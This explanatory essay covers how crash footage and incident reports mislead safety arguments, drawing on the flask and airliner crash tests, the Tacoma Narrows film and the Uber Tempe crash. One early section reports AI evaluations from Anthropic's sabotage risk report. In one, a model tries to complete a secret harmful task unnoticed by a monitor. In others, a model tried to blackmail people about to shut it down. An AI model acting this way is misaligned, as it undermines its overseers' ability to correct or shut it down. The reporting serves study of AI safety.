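# How failure images and incident reports shape and mislead safety arguments about AI systems

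## What is a safety argument, and what can one failure prove?

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system is, or is not, safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long made such arguments about ships, bridges and reactors, and people now make them about self-driving cars and AI models. These arguments often rely heavily on failures. A critic points to a film of a crash, or a screenshot of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, and the manufacturer responds by citing millions of miles or conversations in which nothing went wrong. A failure image is any photograph, film, screenshot or transcript excerpt that shows a system failing. A genuine failure image can support a much weaker conclusion than viewers draw from it, but it can also be the first sign of a fault that everyone else has missed.

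A safety case sets out a safety argument in full, including its claims, evidence and assumptions, so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers and hospitals, among others, have since adopted it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the parts as a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. The argument includes the assumptions, which are whatever must be true for the evidence to bear on the claim.

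### An example: Anthropic's sabotage risk report

In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published a safety argument about sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage risk is the risk that the model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The top claim in Anthropic (2025) is that this risk is "very low but not negligible", and three further claims support it. The first is that Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. The second is that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. The third is that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions.

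Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of a model under conditions the tester chooses. In one of them, SHADE-Arena, the model works as an AI agent, which means it carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. It gets an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, and the testers check whether it finishes the secret job without a monitor noticing. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the secret job. For the claim about goals, Anthropic relied on monitoring and on an audit that used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model.

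The audit found that, in extreme invented scenarios, the model sometimes tried to blackmail the people who were about to shut it down. One transcript of such a run (the full record of the model's instructions, text and actions) doesn't refute the safety argument, because Anthropic's claim about Opus 4's goals included the caveat that the model may still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. Someone who had read only the transcript might think otherwise. Whether such a caveat is honest precision or a convenient escape depends on what evidence its writer would accept against the claim.

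Anthropic's document closes with a list of the assumptions its conclusion rests on, each paired with a finding that could undermine it. One assumption is that the audit's methods are good enough to find dangerous goals in a model of this capability. The paired finding is that an already audited model attempts an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action, of a kind that could substantially raise the risk of one of the catastrophes under study. One such attempt would be enough to put the assumption in doubt, at least until someone investigated further.

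METR (2025), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also checked the argument. It read the unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence that Anthropic had not published. Early on, it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions it expected the argument to rest on. METR agreed that the risk was low but did not accept every step of the argument. It thought the claim that Opus 4 cannot hide its reasoning was vague about which tasks it covered, and did not hold for simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about whether the model was being tested. Some of Anthropic's inferences from the claim might therefore be overconfident. Reviewers cannot check a screenshot in this way, because it has no numbered steps to disagree with.

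In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they chose the term "risk report" over "safety case" because the latter might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance. But Bowman, the lead author, used "safety case" in the title of a later talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), which describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people.

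OpenAI has since adopted safety cases too. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described them as an "aspirational north star". By November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes, alongside a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

Specialists in older industries have doubts about how AI developers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that these developers tend to test a finished model and call it safe because they found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for the most advanced AI. If a safety argument rests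 mostly on tests that found nothing wrong, one bad transcript can remove most of its support, unless the design provides independent reasons to think the system is safe.

### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or came close to causing it. A near miss is an incident in which harm was possible but did not occur, such as an empty lift dropping two floors. The workplace standard ISO 45001 defines the terms in much the same way, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, has drafted a stricter definition for AI. In *Name it to tame it*, an "AI incident" requires actual harm, and an event that was only potentially harmful is an "AI hazard". So if an AI agent starts to delete a customer's database and an engineer stops it in time, an incident register using the wider definition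 would include the event, and one using the OECD's would not. The wider definition is more useful for safety arguments because near misses and accidents often have the same causes.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as the number of trips for a lift, miles driven for a car, or conversations for a chatbot. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, so a lift that drops twice in a million trips has a rate of two per million. Selection bias is the error that occurs when the cases someone sees differ systematically from the cases that exist. For example, a doctor who judges how dangerous cycling is from emergency room patients sees only the cyclists who were injured.

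Counts of AI failures usually come without a measure of how much the systems were used. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes a rise in the Stanford AI Index from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work, but the number of incidents per use may have risen or fallen, depending on how much AI use grew. Reporting habits can also change a count. OSHwiki notes that when a workplace campaigns for near-miss reports, the reports increase although the risks have not. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which gathers 487 public disclosures about AI agents, describes itself as a selected collection and declines to estimate failure rates from it.

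### Four things a failure can do in an argument

A failure can refute a claim that something never happens, show that something is possible, suggest a mechanism, or help to estimate a rate. A single case does not do all four equally well. The sinking of the *Titanic* on its first voyage, in 1912, illustrates all four.

A single case is strongest as a refutation. One sinking disproves the claim that a ship cannot sink, which no number of safe crossings could have proved. In a lecture reported by Northwestern University (2012), Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote widely about failure, imagined that the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg. Every crossing would then have seemed to confirm that it was unsinkable, and competitors would have built larger and faster ships with the same faulty bulkheads and fewer lifeboats. A single success can also refute a claim that something is impossible. John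 Roebling's bridge over the Niagara gorge, built in 1854, carried trains and survived heavy winds, which British engineers had held that a suspension bridge could not do (NASA, 2013).

A single failure can disprove only an absolute claim. One wreck proves that a ship was not unsinkable, but it doesn't disprove the claim that the ship was very unlikely to sink, though it may make that claim much less plausible. People who argue from failures sometimes refute an absolute claim that nobody on the other side made.

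The same event also shows that something can happen. After 1912, nobody needed a theory to know that a collision with ice could sink a modern liner. For AI models, the corresponding evidence is an output that a tester can reproduce. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a reproduced failure shows that the model is capable of the output, while a clean record hardly distinguishes a model that is incapable of it from one that produces it very rarely. Both uses of the event require it to have happened as described, in the system that the claim is about. A reproduced failure also shows only what the model can do under the test conditions, and the tester may have supplied instructions or tools that no ordinary user would.

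A single failure is even weaker evidence about its mechanism. The *Titanic* had low bulkheads, it was travelling fast, and people have blamed its rivets. All of this was true of the same ship on the same night, so we can't tell from the sinking alone how much each contributed. Investigators can form hypotheses from a wreck, but to choose among them they need more evidence, such as tests on the recovered metal or other ships that shared only one of these features. AI researchers have an advantage over shipbuilders because they can often run a model again from the same starting point with one thing changed. Until someone does that, a transcript in which an agent deletes the wrong files fits an ambiguous instruction about as well as it fits a reckless model.

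A single failure cannot establish a failure rate. Dividing one sinking by one voyage gives an implausible rate of 100 per cent for ocean liners, while dividing it by all liner crossings of the period gives a tiny rate. Nothing in the wreck shows which denominator is right, and someone has to count the crossings. Even then, a single event leaves the rate very uncertain. One failure in 1,000 trips is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180.

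### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone who is undecided between two explanations. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a hotel buys 1,000 kettles from one batch. Within a month, 1 kettle in 1,000 leaks if the batch is sound, and 50 in 1,000 leak if it has a bad seal. About one batch in 100 has the bad seal, so the odds that this batch is bad start at 1 to 99. The manager picks a kettle at random, watches it for a month, and it leaks. A leak is 50 times as probable with a bad batch as with a sound one, so the odds become 50 to 99, and the probability of a bad batch rises from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. If the kettle had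 stayed dry, which is 0.95 times as probable with a bad batch as with a sound one, the probability would have stayed at about 1 per cent.

Suppose instead that the manager tests nothing, and a guest posts a photograph of a leaking kettle. Suppose also that any leak in the hotel would have led to such a photograph. The relevant probability is then that at least one of the 1,000 kettles leaks, which is almost 100 per cent for a bad batch but already 63 per cent for a sound one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the probability of a bad batch rises only from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The same kettle could appear in both stories, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the manager learned of it, which the photograph does not show. A count of leaking kettles would be far more useful. A sound batch should produce about one, so 40 would make a bad batch almost certain.

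Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI evaluations. Suppose a model is tested on 520 prompts, and it gives harmful answers at a rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Exactly one harmful answer favours the higher rate by a ratio of only 1.54. No harmful answers gives a ratio of 0.77, which is weak evidence for the lower rate. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the test should produce about five harmful answers at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. Exactly one harmful answer then favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. A single failure can therefore count for or against a system, depending on how many were expected.

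Whether a model can give a harmful answer is a different question from how often it does. If a testing procedure would wrongly report a reproduced harmful answer one time in 20, then a reproduced answer favours "this model can do it" over "it cannot" by 20 to 1, however often the model gives such answers. So one person can correctly call a transcript strong evidence that the model can give a harmful answer, while another correctly calls it weak evidence of how often it does.

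### Two opposite errors

One mistake is to give a vivid failure too much weight. A viewer may treat the photographed kettle as a randomly chosen example, conclude that something happens often because it can happen, or infer the cause from the picture alone.

The opposite error is to explain away a real warning. People can find a separate excuse for each failure (the operator was careless, the test was artificial, the prompt was strange) until no failure could count as evidence. Near misses are especially easy to dismiss because they ended well, and workplaces often ignore them, according to OSHwiki. The error is hard to spot because the excuses are sometimes correct. But each excuse implies that the failure was about as likely in a safe system as in an unsafe one, which is a factual claim that people can check. That claim is more credible from people who wrote down beforehand what would change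 their minds, as Anthropic did in its list of assumptions.

Guarding against one of these errors does not prevent the other, and may make it more likely. Someone who has learned how little a photograph proves has a reason to dismiss the next one, even if it shows a bad batch.

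## How can the picture of one failure settle a design debate?

In 1984 two public bodies, one British and one American, staged crashes on camera as safety tests. Many viewers concluded that nuclear fuel containers were safe after one survived the British crash intact. The American crash left an airliner on fire, and many viewers concluded that the fire-resistant fuel in its tanks did not work. In *Crash!*, the sociologists Collins and Pinch (2002) argued that neither film could support the conclusion people drew from it. The engineers' reports largely support this argument, although the American decision about the fuel was based on more than the film.

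### The train and the flask

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board sent spent fuel from its reactors by rail in flasks, which are thick steel boxes weighing about 48 tonnes. By the mid-1980s it had made more than 7,000 such journeys without an accident that released radioactivity, according to Blythe, Hart and colleagues in *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*. People still worried. They objected that the board tested its designs on scale models and that the international rules, which also covered fire and immersion, tested impact with a drop of only 9 metres. A flask dropped from that height lands at about 30 mph, and trains go much faster.

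The board spent four years and some £4 million on its reply, according to *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007). Its engineers dropped flasks at one-eighth, one-quarter, one-half and full scale onto an unyielding target and compared the results with computer models. They also ran quarter-scale locomotives into quarter-scale flasks. So before they staged the real collision, they had calculated roughly how it would go.

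On 17 July 1984 a locomotive pulling three coaches hit a flask at 100 mph on a test track in Leicestershire, in front of about 2,000 spectators and a live television audience. The engineers had turned the edge of the lid towards the train so that the wheels and tow-hook would do the most damage to the lid bolts. In the film the locomotive crumples in a burst of flame, and the flask comes to rest some 55 metres down the track. The flask lost 0.002 of its 0.69 megapascals of internal pressure. The gauge could barely register so small a drop, but if the drop was real, about half a litre of water had escaped. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, told the cameras that anyone who still doubted was "not going to be convinced by anything".

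Blythe and colleagues report that instruments on the flask measured a peak force of 29 meganewtons in the train crash and 75 in the 9-metre drop. The drop was slower, but its peak force was about 2.6 times as high because an unyielding target leaves the flask to absorb nearly all of the energy, whereas a locomotive crushes on impact and absorbs much of it. Television viewers see speed and wreckage, neither of which shows how much force acted on the flask. The drop test was therefore better evidence of the flask's strength.

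The crash also tested only one flask design in one kind of accident. The board had surveyed 1,535 km of road and rail routes and picked a high-speed train crash as the worst combination of likelihood and severity. It expected an accident that severe about once in 75,000 years. For rarer accidents, such as a flask falling more than 20 metres onto rock after an earlier impact, the safety argument relied on calculations and other tests that the film did not show.

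The board had never meant to change the flask, and it didn't do so afterwards. It published a booklet called *The CEGB Proves its Point*. Garside, in *Operation Smash Hit!*, a post for Britain's National Railway Museum, says that the critics "mostly" fell silent, and spent fuel still travels by rail. The board's conclusion was well supported, mostly by the hundred or so tests that hardly anyone watched.

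### The airliner and its fuel

When an airliner's fuel tanks burst in a crash, the rushing air can break the fuel into a fine mist, which a single spark will turn into a fireball. Antimisting kerosene was jet fuel with a long-chain polymer added so that it broke into coarse drops, which are harder to light. Engines need a fine spray, though, so each one also needed a device called a degrader to undo the polymer's effect just before the fuel burned. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had worked on safer fuels since the 1960s and wanted to know whether to require this one.

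The FAA and NASA prepared an old Boeing 720 to fly by remote control, with dummies in most of its 75 or so seats. The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) describes the plan. The aircraft would touch down in the California desert at about 150 knots with its wheels up, wings level and nose pointing straight ahead. It would then slide into eight steel blades that would slit open the wing tanks, and past rows of lit lamps that could ignite the fuel. The same crash would test new seats, windows and flight recorders. Preparation took more than four years, according to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), and the last flight lasted under nine minutes.

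On 1 December 1984 the aircraft came down at nearly the right speed but rolling, with its nose 13 degrees to the left. Its left outboard engine hit the ground about 410 feet short of the target. The aircraft kept turning as it slid and was almost 40 degrees off line when it reached the blades. One blade went into an engine on the right wing and stopped it within a third of a revolution. A tenth of a second later a fire started there, fed by oil, hydraulic fluid and fuel that had already passed through the degrader. The torn wing was spilling the rest of its fuel in the same place.

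During a crash-landing test, a fireball covered the plane's fuselage for about nine seconds. FAA Administrator Donald Engen later told Congress that some passengers could have survived and escaped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Data From Crash-Landing Test Cited*, Representative William Carney, who had watched the crash, replied that there was "no way I'd ever be convinced that it was survivable".

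The engineers also thought at first that the fuel had failed to suppress the fireball and had then formed a large burning pool. The FAA's *Proceedings of Fuel Safety Workshop* (1985) describes how they corrected this impression using the high-speed film. When the fireball lifts in the film, there is no large pool, and the painted markings on the fuselage are only lightly sooted. The fire that gutted the cabin came from burning fuel that had entered the hold through an open cargo door and the holes cut by the blades, and it burned up through the floor. The footage that persuaded the public that the fuel had failed was also the best evidence of what had gone wrong, for people who could slow it down and knew what to look for.

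The claim that the sideways slide had kept the fire going in the crash could still have been an excuse, so the FAA tried to test it. Its engineers mounted a small jet engine in front of a dummy wing, blew air over both and released the fuel. In the last of five runs, with the engine pointing straight ahead, they lit a fire and then drove a steel rod into the engine to stop it. The fire went out although fuel was still flowing, and the FAA took this as support for the claim. But none of the five runs combined a stopped engine with a sideways angle, so the tests could not show whether the angle made the difference. Another of these untelevised runs exposed a problem with the fuel that earlier work had missed. Fuel caught in the exhaust of a running engine broke up and burned much like ordinary kerosene.

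The FAA also reviewed American accidents from 1964 to 1983 and found 72 post-crash fires with enough data to classify. None resembled the test crash as it happened, and 13 resembled the crash as planned. The FAA concluded that the fuel would have prevented 345 of the 347 deaths from fire. Both results are weaker than they look. To count as similar to the crash as it happened, an accident had to meet five conditions, including a sideways angle of at least 30 degrees. Few accidents would meet all five, and the FAA chose them after seeing the crash. The figure of 345 assumes that the fuel works wherever its developers expected it to, which is what the crash was supposed to test.

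Most specialists thought the test was a poor one. Hayduk (1986), in the NASA summary *Full-Scale Transport controlled Impact Demonstration*, calls it a setback for the fuel's researchers but says people generally considered it unrepresentative of the survivable crashes in which the fuel would help. At the FAA workshop, a speaker from ICI, which made the additive, conceded that the fire suppression had failed and asked that the "visual impact" of the television films not end the programme. ICI had an obvious interest, but an engineer from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas made much the same request.

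The FAA nevertheless stopped work on a rule. Engen wrote that the fuel was "not practical for day-to-day airline operation in the foreseeable future", and another FAA official said that it had given too little protection in the crash to justify a rule. But the film of the crash was not the only evidence against the fuel, and a cautious regulator might have made the same decision if the aircraft had landed straight. The airlines' trade association pointed to unsolved technical problems and to government-funded studies that put the costs at several times the benefits. Pumps worked less efficiently with the new fuel, water in it caused trouble, and nobody had run an engine on it for more than a few hours at a time. *Antimisting Fuel Research and Development for Commercial Aircraft Summary Report* (Yaffee, 1986) found no insurmountable technical problem but said that the fuel needed more development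 before airlines could use it.

Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984* credits the test with improving air travel in ways its planners had not intended. This is partly true, since the FAA used the crash data to support stronger seats in new aircraft. The plane also carried fire-resistant seat cushions and floor-level lighting, but the rules on those date from 26 November 1984, five days before the crash.

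### Experiments and demonstrations

Collins explains the two cases by distinguishing experiments from demonstrations. People run experiments to find out something that even the specialists do not know. They put on demonstrations to show others what the specialists think they already know, and they choose and rehearse the conditions so that the demonstration works. A demonstration need not be dishonest. When a chemistry teacher drops sodium into water for a class, the reaction is real, but she already knows what will happen.

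The flask crash was a demonstration in this sense. The airliner crash was closer to an experiment, because nobody had crashed a large jet by remote control before or could guarantee how it would hit the ground. But the FAA called it a demonstration and maintained beforehand that it had already proved the fuel concept. The audience judged the crash as a demonstration that had gone wrong.

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that "distance lends enchantment": the further people are from the work, the more decisive a test looks to them, whether it seems to have succeeded or failed. He explains that running a test well takes skills that nobody can fully write down, so specialists can always argue about whether a particular test was done properly. Outsiders see the result without the argument. An engineer watching the fireball knew about the sideways slide,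 the wrecked engine and the degraded fuel, while a viewer at home knew only that the fuel was supposed to resist fire and that there was a fire.

The likelihood ratio is one way to check this. If a blade wrecks an engine and the burning wreckage sits under a torn fuel tank, a large fire is very probable whether or not the fuel works in ordinary crashes. The ratio is then close to 1, so the fire is weak evidence about ordinary crashes. It refutes the claim that the fuel prevents every post-crash fire, but the fuel's more careful supporters never claimed that. People could also have read too much into a perfect landing with no fireball. It would have been evidence for the fuel, but only for a kind of impact that the FAA found in 13 of the 45 survivable accidents it studied.

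A good objection to Collins's distinction is that a public test can teach viewers something even when its organisers are sure of the result. How much viewers learn depends on how likely a bad flask was to fail. Suppose a viewer suspects that the board's calculations are wrong and thinks a badly designed flask would survive such a crash half the time. The flask's survival then favours a good design by two to one, which is modest but real evidence. The board also took a risk, because it could not repeat the crash and a leak would have been broadcast live. Its engineers learned much less than such a viewer about the flask's strength, because they had already seen a flask survive a harder blow.

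The same crash can be a demonstration for the people who stage it and something like an experiment for the people who watch it. The distinction is still useful, but it depends on who was uncertain beforehand and on whether the test could have come out differently. Viewers often cannot tell whether it could have, because the organisers choose the conditions. The board explained why it chose a train crash and why it set the flask at that angle. Without such an explanation, a film of a hard test may look the same as a film of an easy one. The same problem arises when a company or a critic publishes an alarming demonstration of an AI model.

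### When the successes mislead

Engineers can also infer too much from things that have not failed. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, argues that they paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid progress, such as the one in bridge building from the 1840s to the 1930s. His main example is the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which he also discusses at length in *Design Paradigms* (1994). The bridge opened in July 1940 and fell in a moderate gale that November, as a well-known film shows.

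Wind destroyed or badly damaged about ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889. John Roebling studied the early cases and made his own bridges heavy and stiff, with extra stays to hold the deck still. By the 1930s designers had come to treat wind largely as a steady sideways push, rather than something that could set a deck moving. They had recent, successful bridges in mind. The George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931, had nearly double the span of any earlier bridge and at first had no stiffening truss. It stayed still because its deck was wide and extremely heavy. Later designers kept the slender look on much lighter bridges. The deck at Tacoma was 39 feet wide, with side girders only 8 feet deep, and crossed a main span of 2,800 feet.

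This was also selection bias, this time involving successes instead of failures. The success of the George Washington Bridge showed only that a heavy bridge could do without a truss. The cases relevant to light bridges were decades old and easy to dismiss as the work of a more primitive profession.

Petroski knew the bridge had fallen when he wrote, and that knowledge makes the old failures look like obvious warnings. If it had stood, the same neglect might have seemed like sensible confidence in better mathematics. Two facts make his account more than hindsight. Roebling had already drawn the right lesson from those failures almost a century earlier. In 1938 Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the plans for a federal lender, objected that the deck was too narrow for its length.

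### Why a known outcome persuades

Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgment. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four endings had been. One group did not learn the ending. Each of the other groups read that a different ending had really happened. Readers who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated the probability they would have given it.

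Chen, Feldman and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the effect again. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found a moderate effect, an average shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. We should therefore expect that after the desert crash, many people sincerely felt that a fire had been likely all along.

People also judge decisions by their results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from minus 3 to plus 3, the average rating was a little under 1 when the patient lived and about 0 when he died. The students had the same information as the surgeon, so the death was not new evidence about the quality of the decision. When asked, students said that they should not take outcomes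 into account, but they still did. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending, and found a larger effect than the original.

Outside the laboratory, an outcome often does carry information. We rarely know everything the designers knew, and a crash is some evidence that they missed something. The bias is the extra blame or credit that people give after allowing for this. It helped the planners of the flask crash and hurt those of the airliner crash.

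Pictures can make a claim more believable even when they contain no evidence for it. In three experiments reported in *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (2012), Eryn Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph and some without. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and another judged "This famous person is dead". When the celebrity was unfamiliar, a photograph made people in both groups more likely to accept the claim, although the same picture can't support both claims. Short written descriptions had a similar effect. Newman and colleagues think such details make a claim easier to imagine, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

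Newman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the effect appeared when the same people saw some claims with pictures and some without, and disappeared when each person saw only one kind. The advantage of a picture seems to come from the contrast with claims that have none. In the two debates of 1984, the filmed crash competed with tables of forces and accident statistics. But the experiments tested quick judgments about trivia, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for a regulator with months to read reports. A film of a crash also contains real evidence, as the FAA's engineers found when they slowed it down.

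Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that trying to ignore an outcome does not work very well. A more reliable method is to write down beforehand what a test is supposed to look like and what each result would mean. The FAA had set its target speed, angle and landing point before the flight, so anyone can check its claim that the aircraft missed them. But it had not said beforehand what it would conclude about the fuel if the aircraft came in crooked and burned.

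## What can footage of a failure leave out?

The FAA's engineers could correct their first impression of the desert crash because the high-speed film contained the details they needed. Many recordings lack such details. Film of a bridge collapse in 1940 ran at the wrong speed, video of a fatal car crash in 2018 made a lit street look dark, and a clip of another serious crash in 2023 ended just before the worst part. In each case the footage was genuine and people drew a confident conclusion from it, but other evidence showed that they were wrong or had missed something important.

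### The bridge film

On the morning of 7 November 1940, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was rising and falling in the wind, as it had for months. A few minutes after 10 o'clock it began to twist, with one edge going up as the other went down. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell into the water, and about six minutes later almost all the rest of the centre span followed. Four people filmed parts of this. Barney Elliott, a professional photographer, filmed an engineering professor, Frederick Burt Farquharson, walking near the deck's middle line, which stayed almost still as the deck twisted. T. Harbine Monroe, from the same camera shop, filmed part of the collapse.

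Most people now see these films as video. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, found that the video versions show the twisting 50 per cent too fast. Farquharson timed the last oscillations with a stopwatch at 12 a minute, or five seconds each. Each oscillation takes up 80 frames of the original film, so the camera must have run at 16 frames per second, the usual rate for silent film. The technicians who converted the film to video decades later assumed 24 frames per second, the rate for sound film. Video plays at about 30 frames per second, so they turned every four film frames into five video frames. Each oscillation then took up 100 video frames, or three and a third seconds, and the bridge appeared to twist 18 times a minute.

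Even someone who times the video carefully today will get 18. For a movement of a given size, acceleration is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a student who calculated the deck's acceleration from the video would get 2.25 times the true figure.

Monroe's film of the collapse needed a separate check, because nobody had timed the falling roadway. Olson and colleagues took distances from drawings of the bridge and worked out how fast the pieces accelerated as they fell. The answer matched gravity only if Monroe's camera had run at 24 frames per second. The technicians' assumption was therefore right for his film, and the collapse plays at its true speed. A viewer who watches the twisting and then the collapse sees one sequence speeded up and the other not, with nothing on the screen to mark the change. (Frame rates also mattered in a later dispute, over videos of Patriot missiles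 in the 1991 Gulf War.)

Many viewers also learned the wrong cause. From the 1960s, physics teachers showed their classes a short version of the film with a title announcing the start of "resonance vibration". The New York Times had given the same explanation two days after the collapse, and a well-known textbook repeated it. In resonance, a force with its own rhythm matches an object's natural rhythm and the movement builds up, as when someone pushes a child on a swing at the right moments. If the wind did this to a bridge, the twisting would be strongest at the wind speed that produced the matching rhythm, and weaker at higher and lower speeds.

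Later researchers found no such peak. According to the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan, whose 1991 article Olson and colleagues summarise, the wind's effect on the twisting increased steadily with wind speed. They attributed the collapse to self-reinforcing motion, which can occur even in a constant wind. Once the deck tilts slightly, the air flows differently above and below it and forms large eddies. The resulting change in pressure pushes the deck further in the direction it is already turning. The deck's own movement sets the rhythm of the force, so the wind does not have to pulse in time with the bridge.

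In each oscillation, the wind adds some energy and friction within the structure removes some. In a light wind, friction removes more than the wind adds, so a small twist dies away. Above a certain wind speed, the wind adds more than friction removes, and the twists grow until something limits them or part of the structure breaks. Engineers call this negative damping because the wind acts like friction that adds energy instead of removing it.

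The film could not show which explanation was right, because a deck that twists rhythmically looks the same under both. The explanations differ in how the twisting changes with wind speed, and a film of one morning's gale covers only a narrow range of speeds. The mistake seems to have misled physics students more than bridge builders, who now make decks stiff, add dampers and sometimes leave a slot down the middle to even out the pressure.

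### The dark street in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. In the dashcam video, Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact, her shoes first and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, was among those who concluded from the video that nobody could have avoided the crash, according to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019).

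The car's own data contradicted this. The US National Transportation Safety Board used that data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In that reconstruction, radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light and doesn't depend on street lamps, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software then tracked her until the crash without ever classifying her as a pedestrian.

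| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
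| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Every time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding one would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent braking, and it relied on the employee to act. The car sounded an alert only after the pause, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written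 before the final report, puts the alert at the start of the pause, which would have given the employee another second to react.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran the same model of car at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and it also either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot. The dark video had led people to ask whether anyone could have seen Herzberg in time, but the data later showed that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, so people could then ask why it did not brake.

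A second camera, pointing at the employee, recorded her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes, and for most of the last six seconds, but it did not show what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that came with the driving system. The tablet's log contained no input from her at that time, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor supervision and risk assessment as contributing factors.

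The street was also much brighter than it looks in the dashcam video, as NTSB's investigators noticed when they visited at the same time of night. Phoenix New Times filmed the scene too, and its video came out brighter, but that shows only that the two cameras recorded it differently. In 2019 a company working for the Tempe police measured the light and found two to three times as much as a driver with normal sight needs to see colour and fine detail. It concluded that the employee could have recognised a crossing pedestrian from 1,700 feet away, even without headlights, but it could not explain why Uber's video was so dark. According to Phoenix New Times, Tempe's investigators eventually called the crash "entirely avoidable", the reverse of what their chief had first said.

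That probably goes too far in the other direction, because drivers don't notice everything they could see. The NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg when the radar first detected her. The car was then coming out of a curve below an overpass, and drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road ahead was straight and she was in the area that drivers normally scan. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to react, and that this was "likely" enough time.

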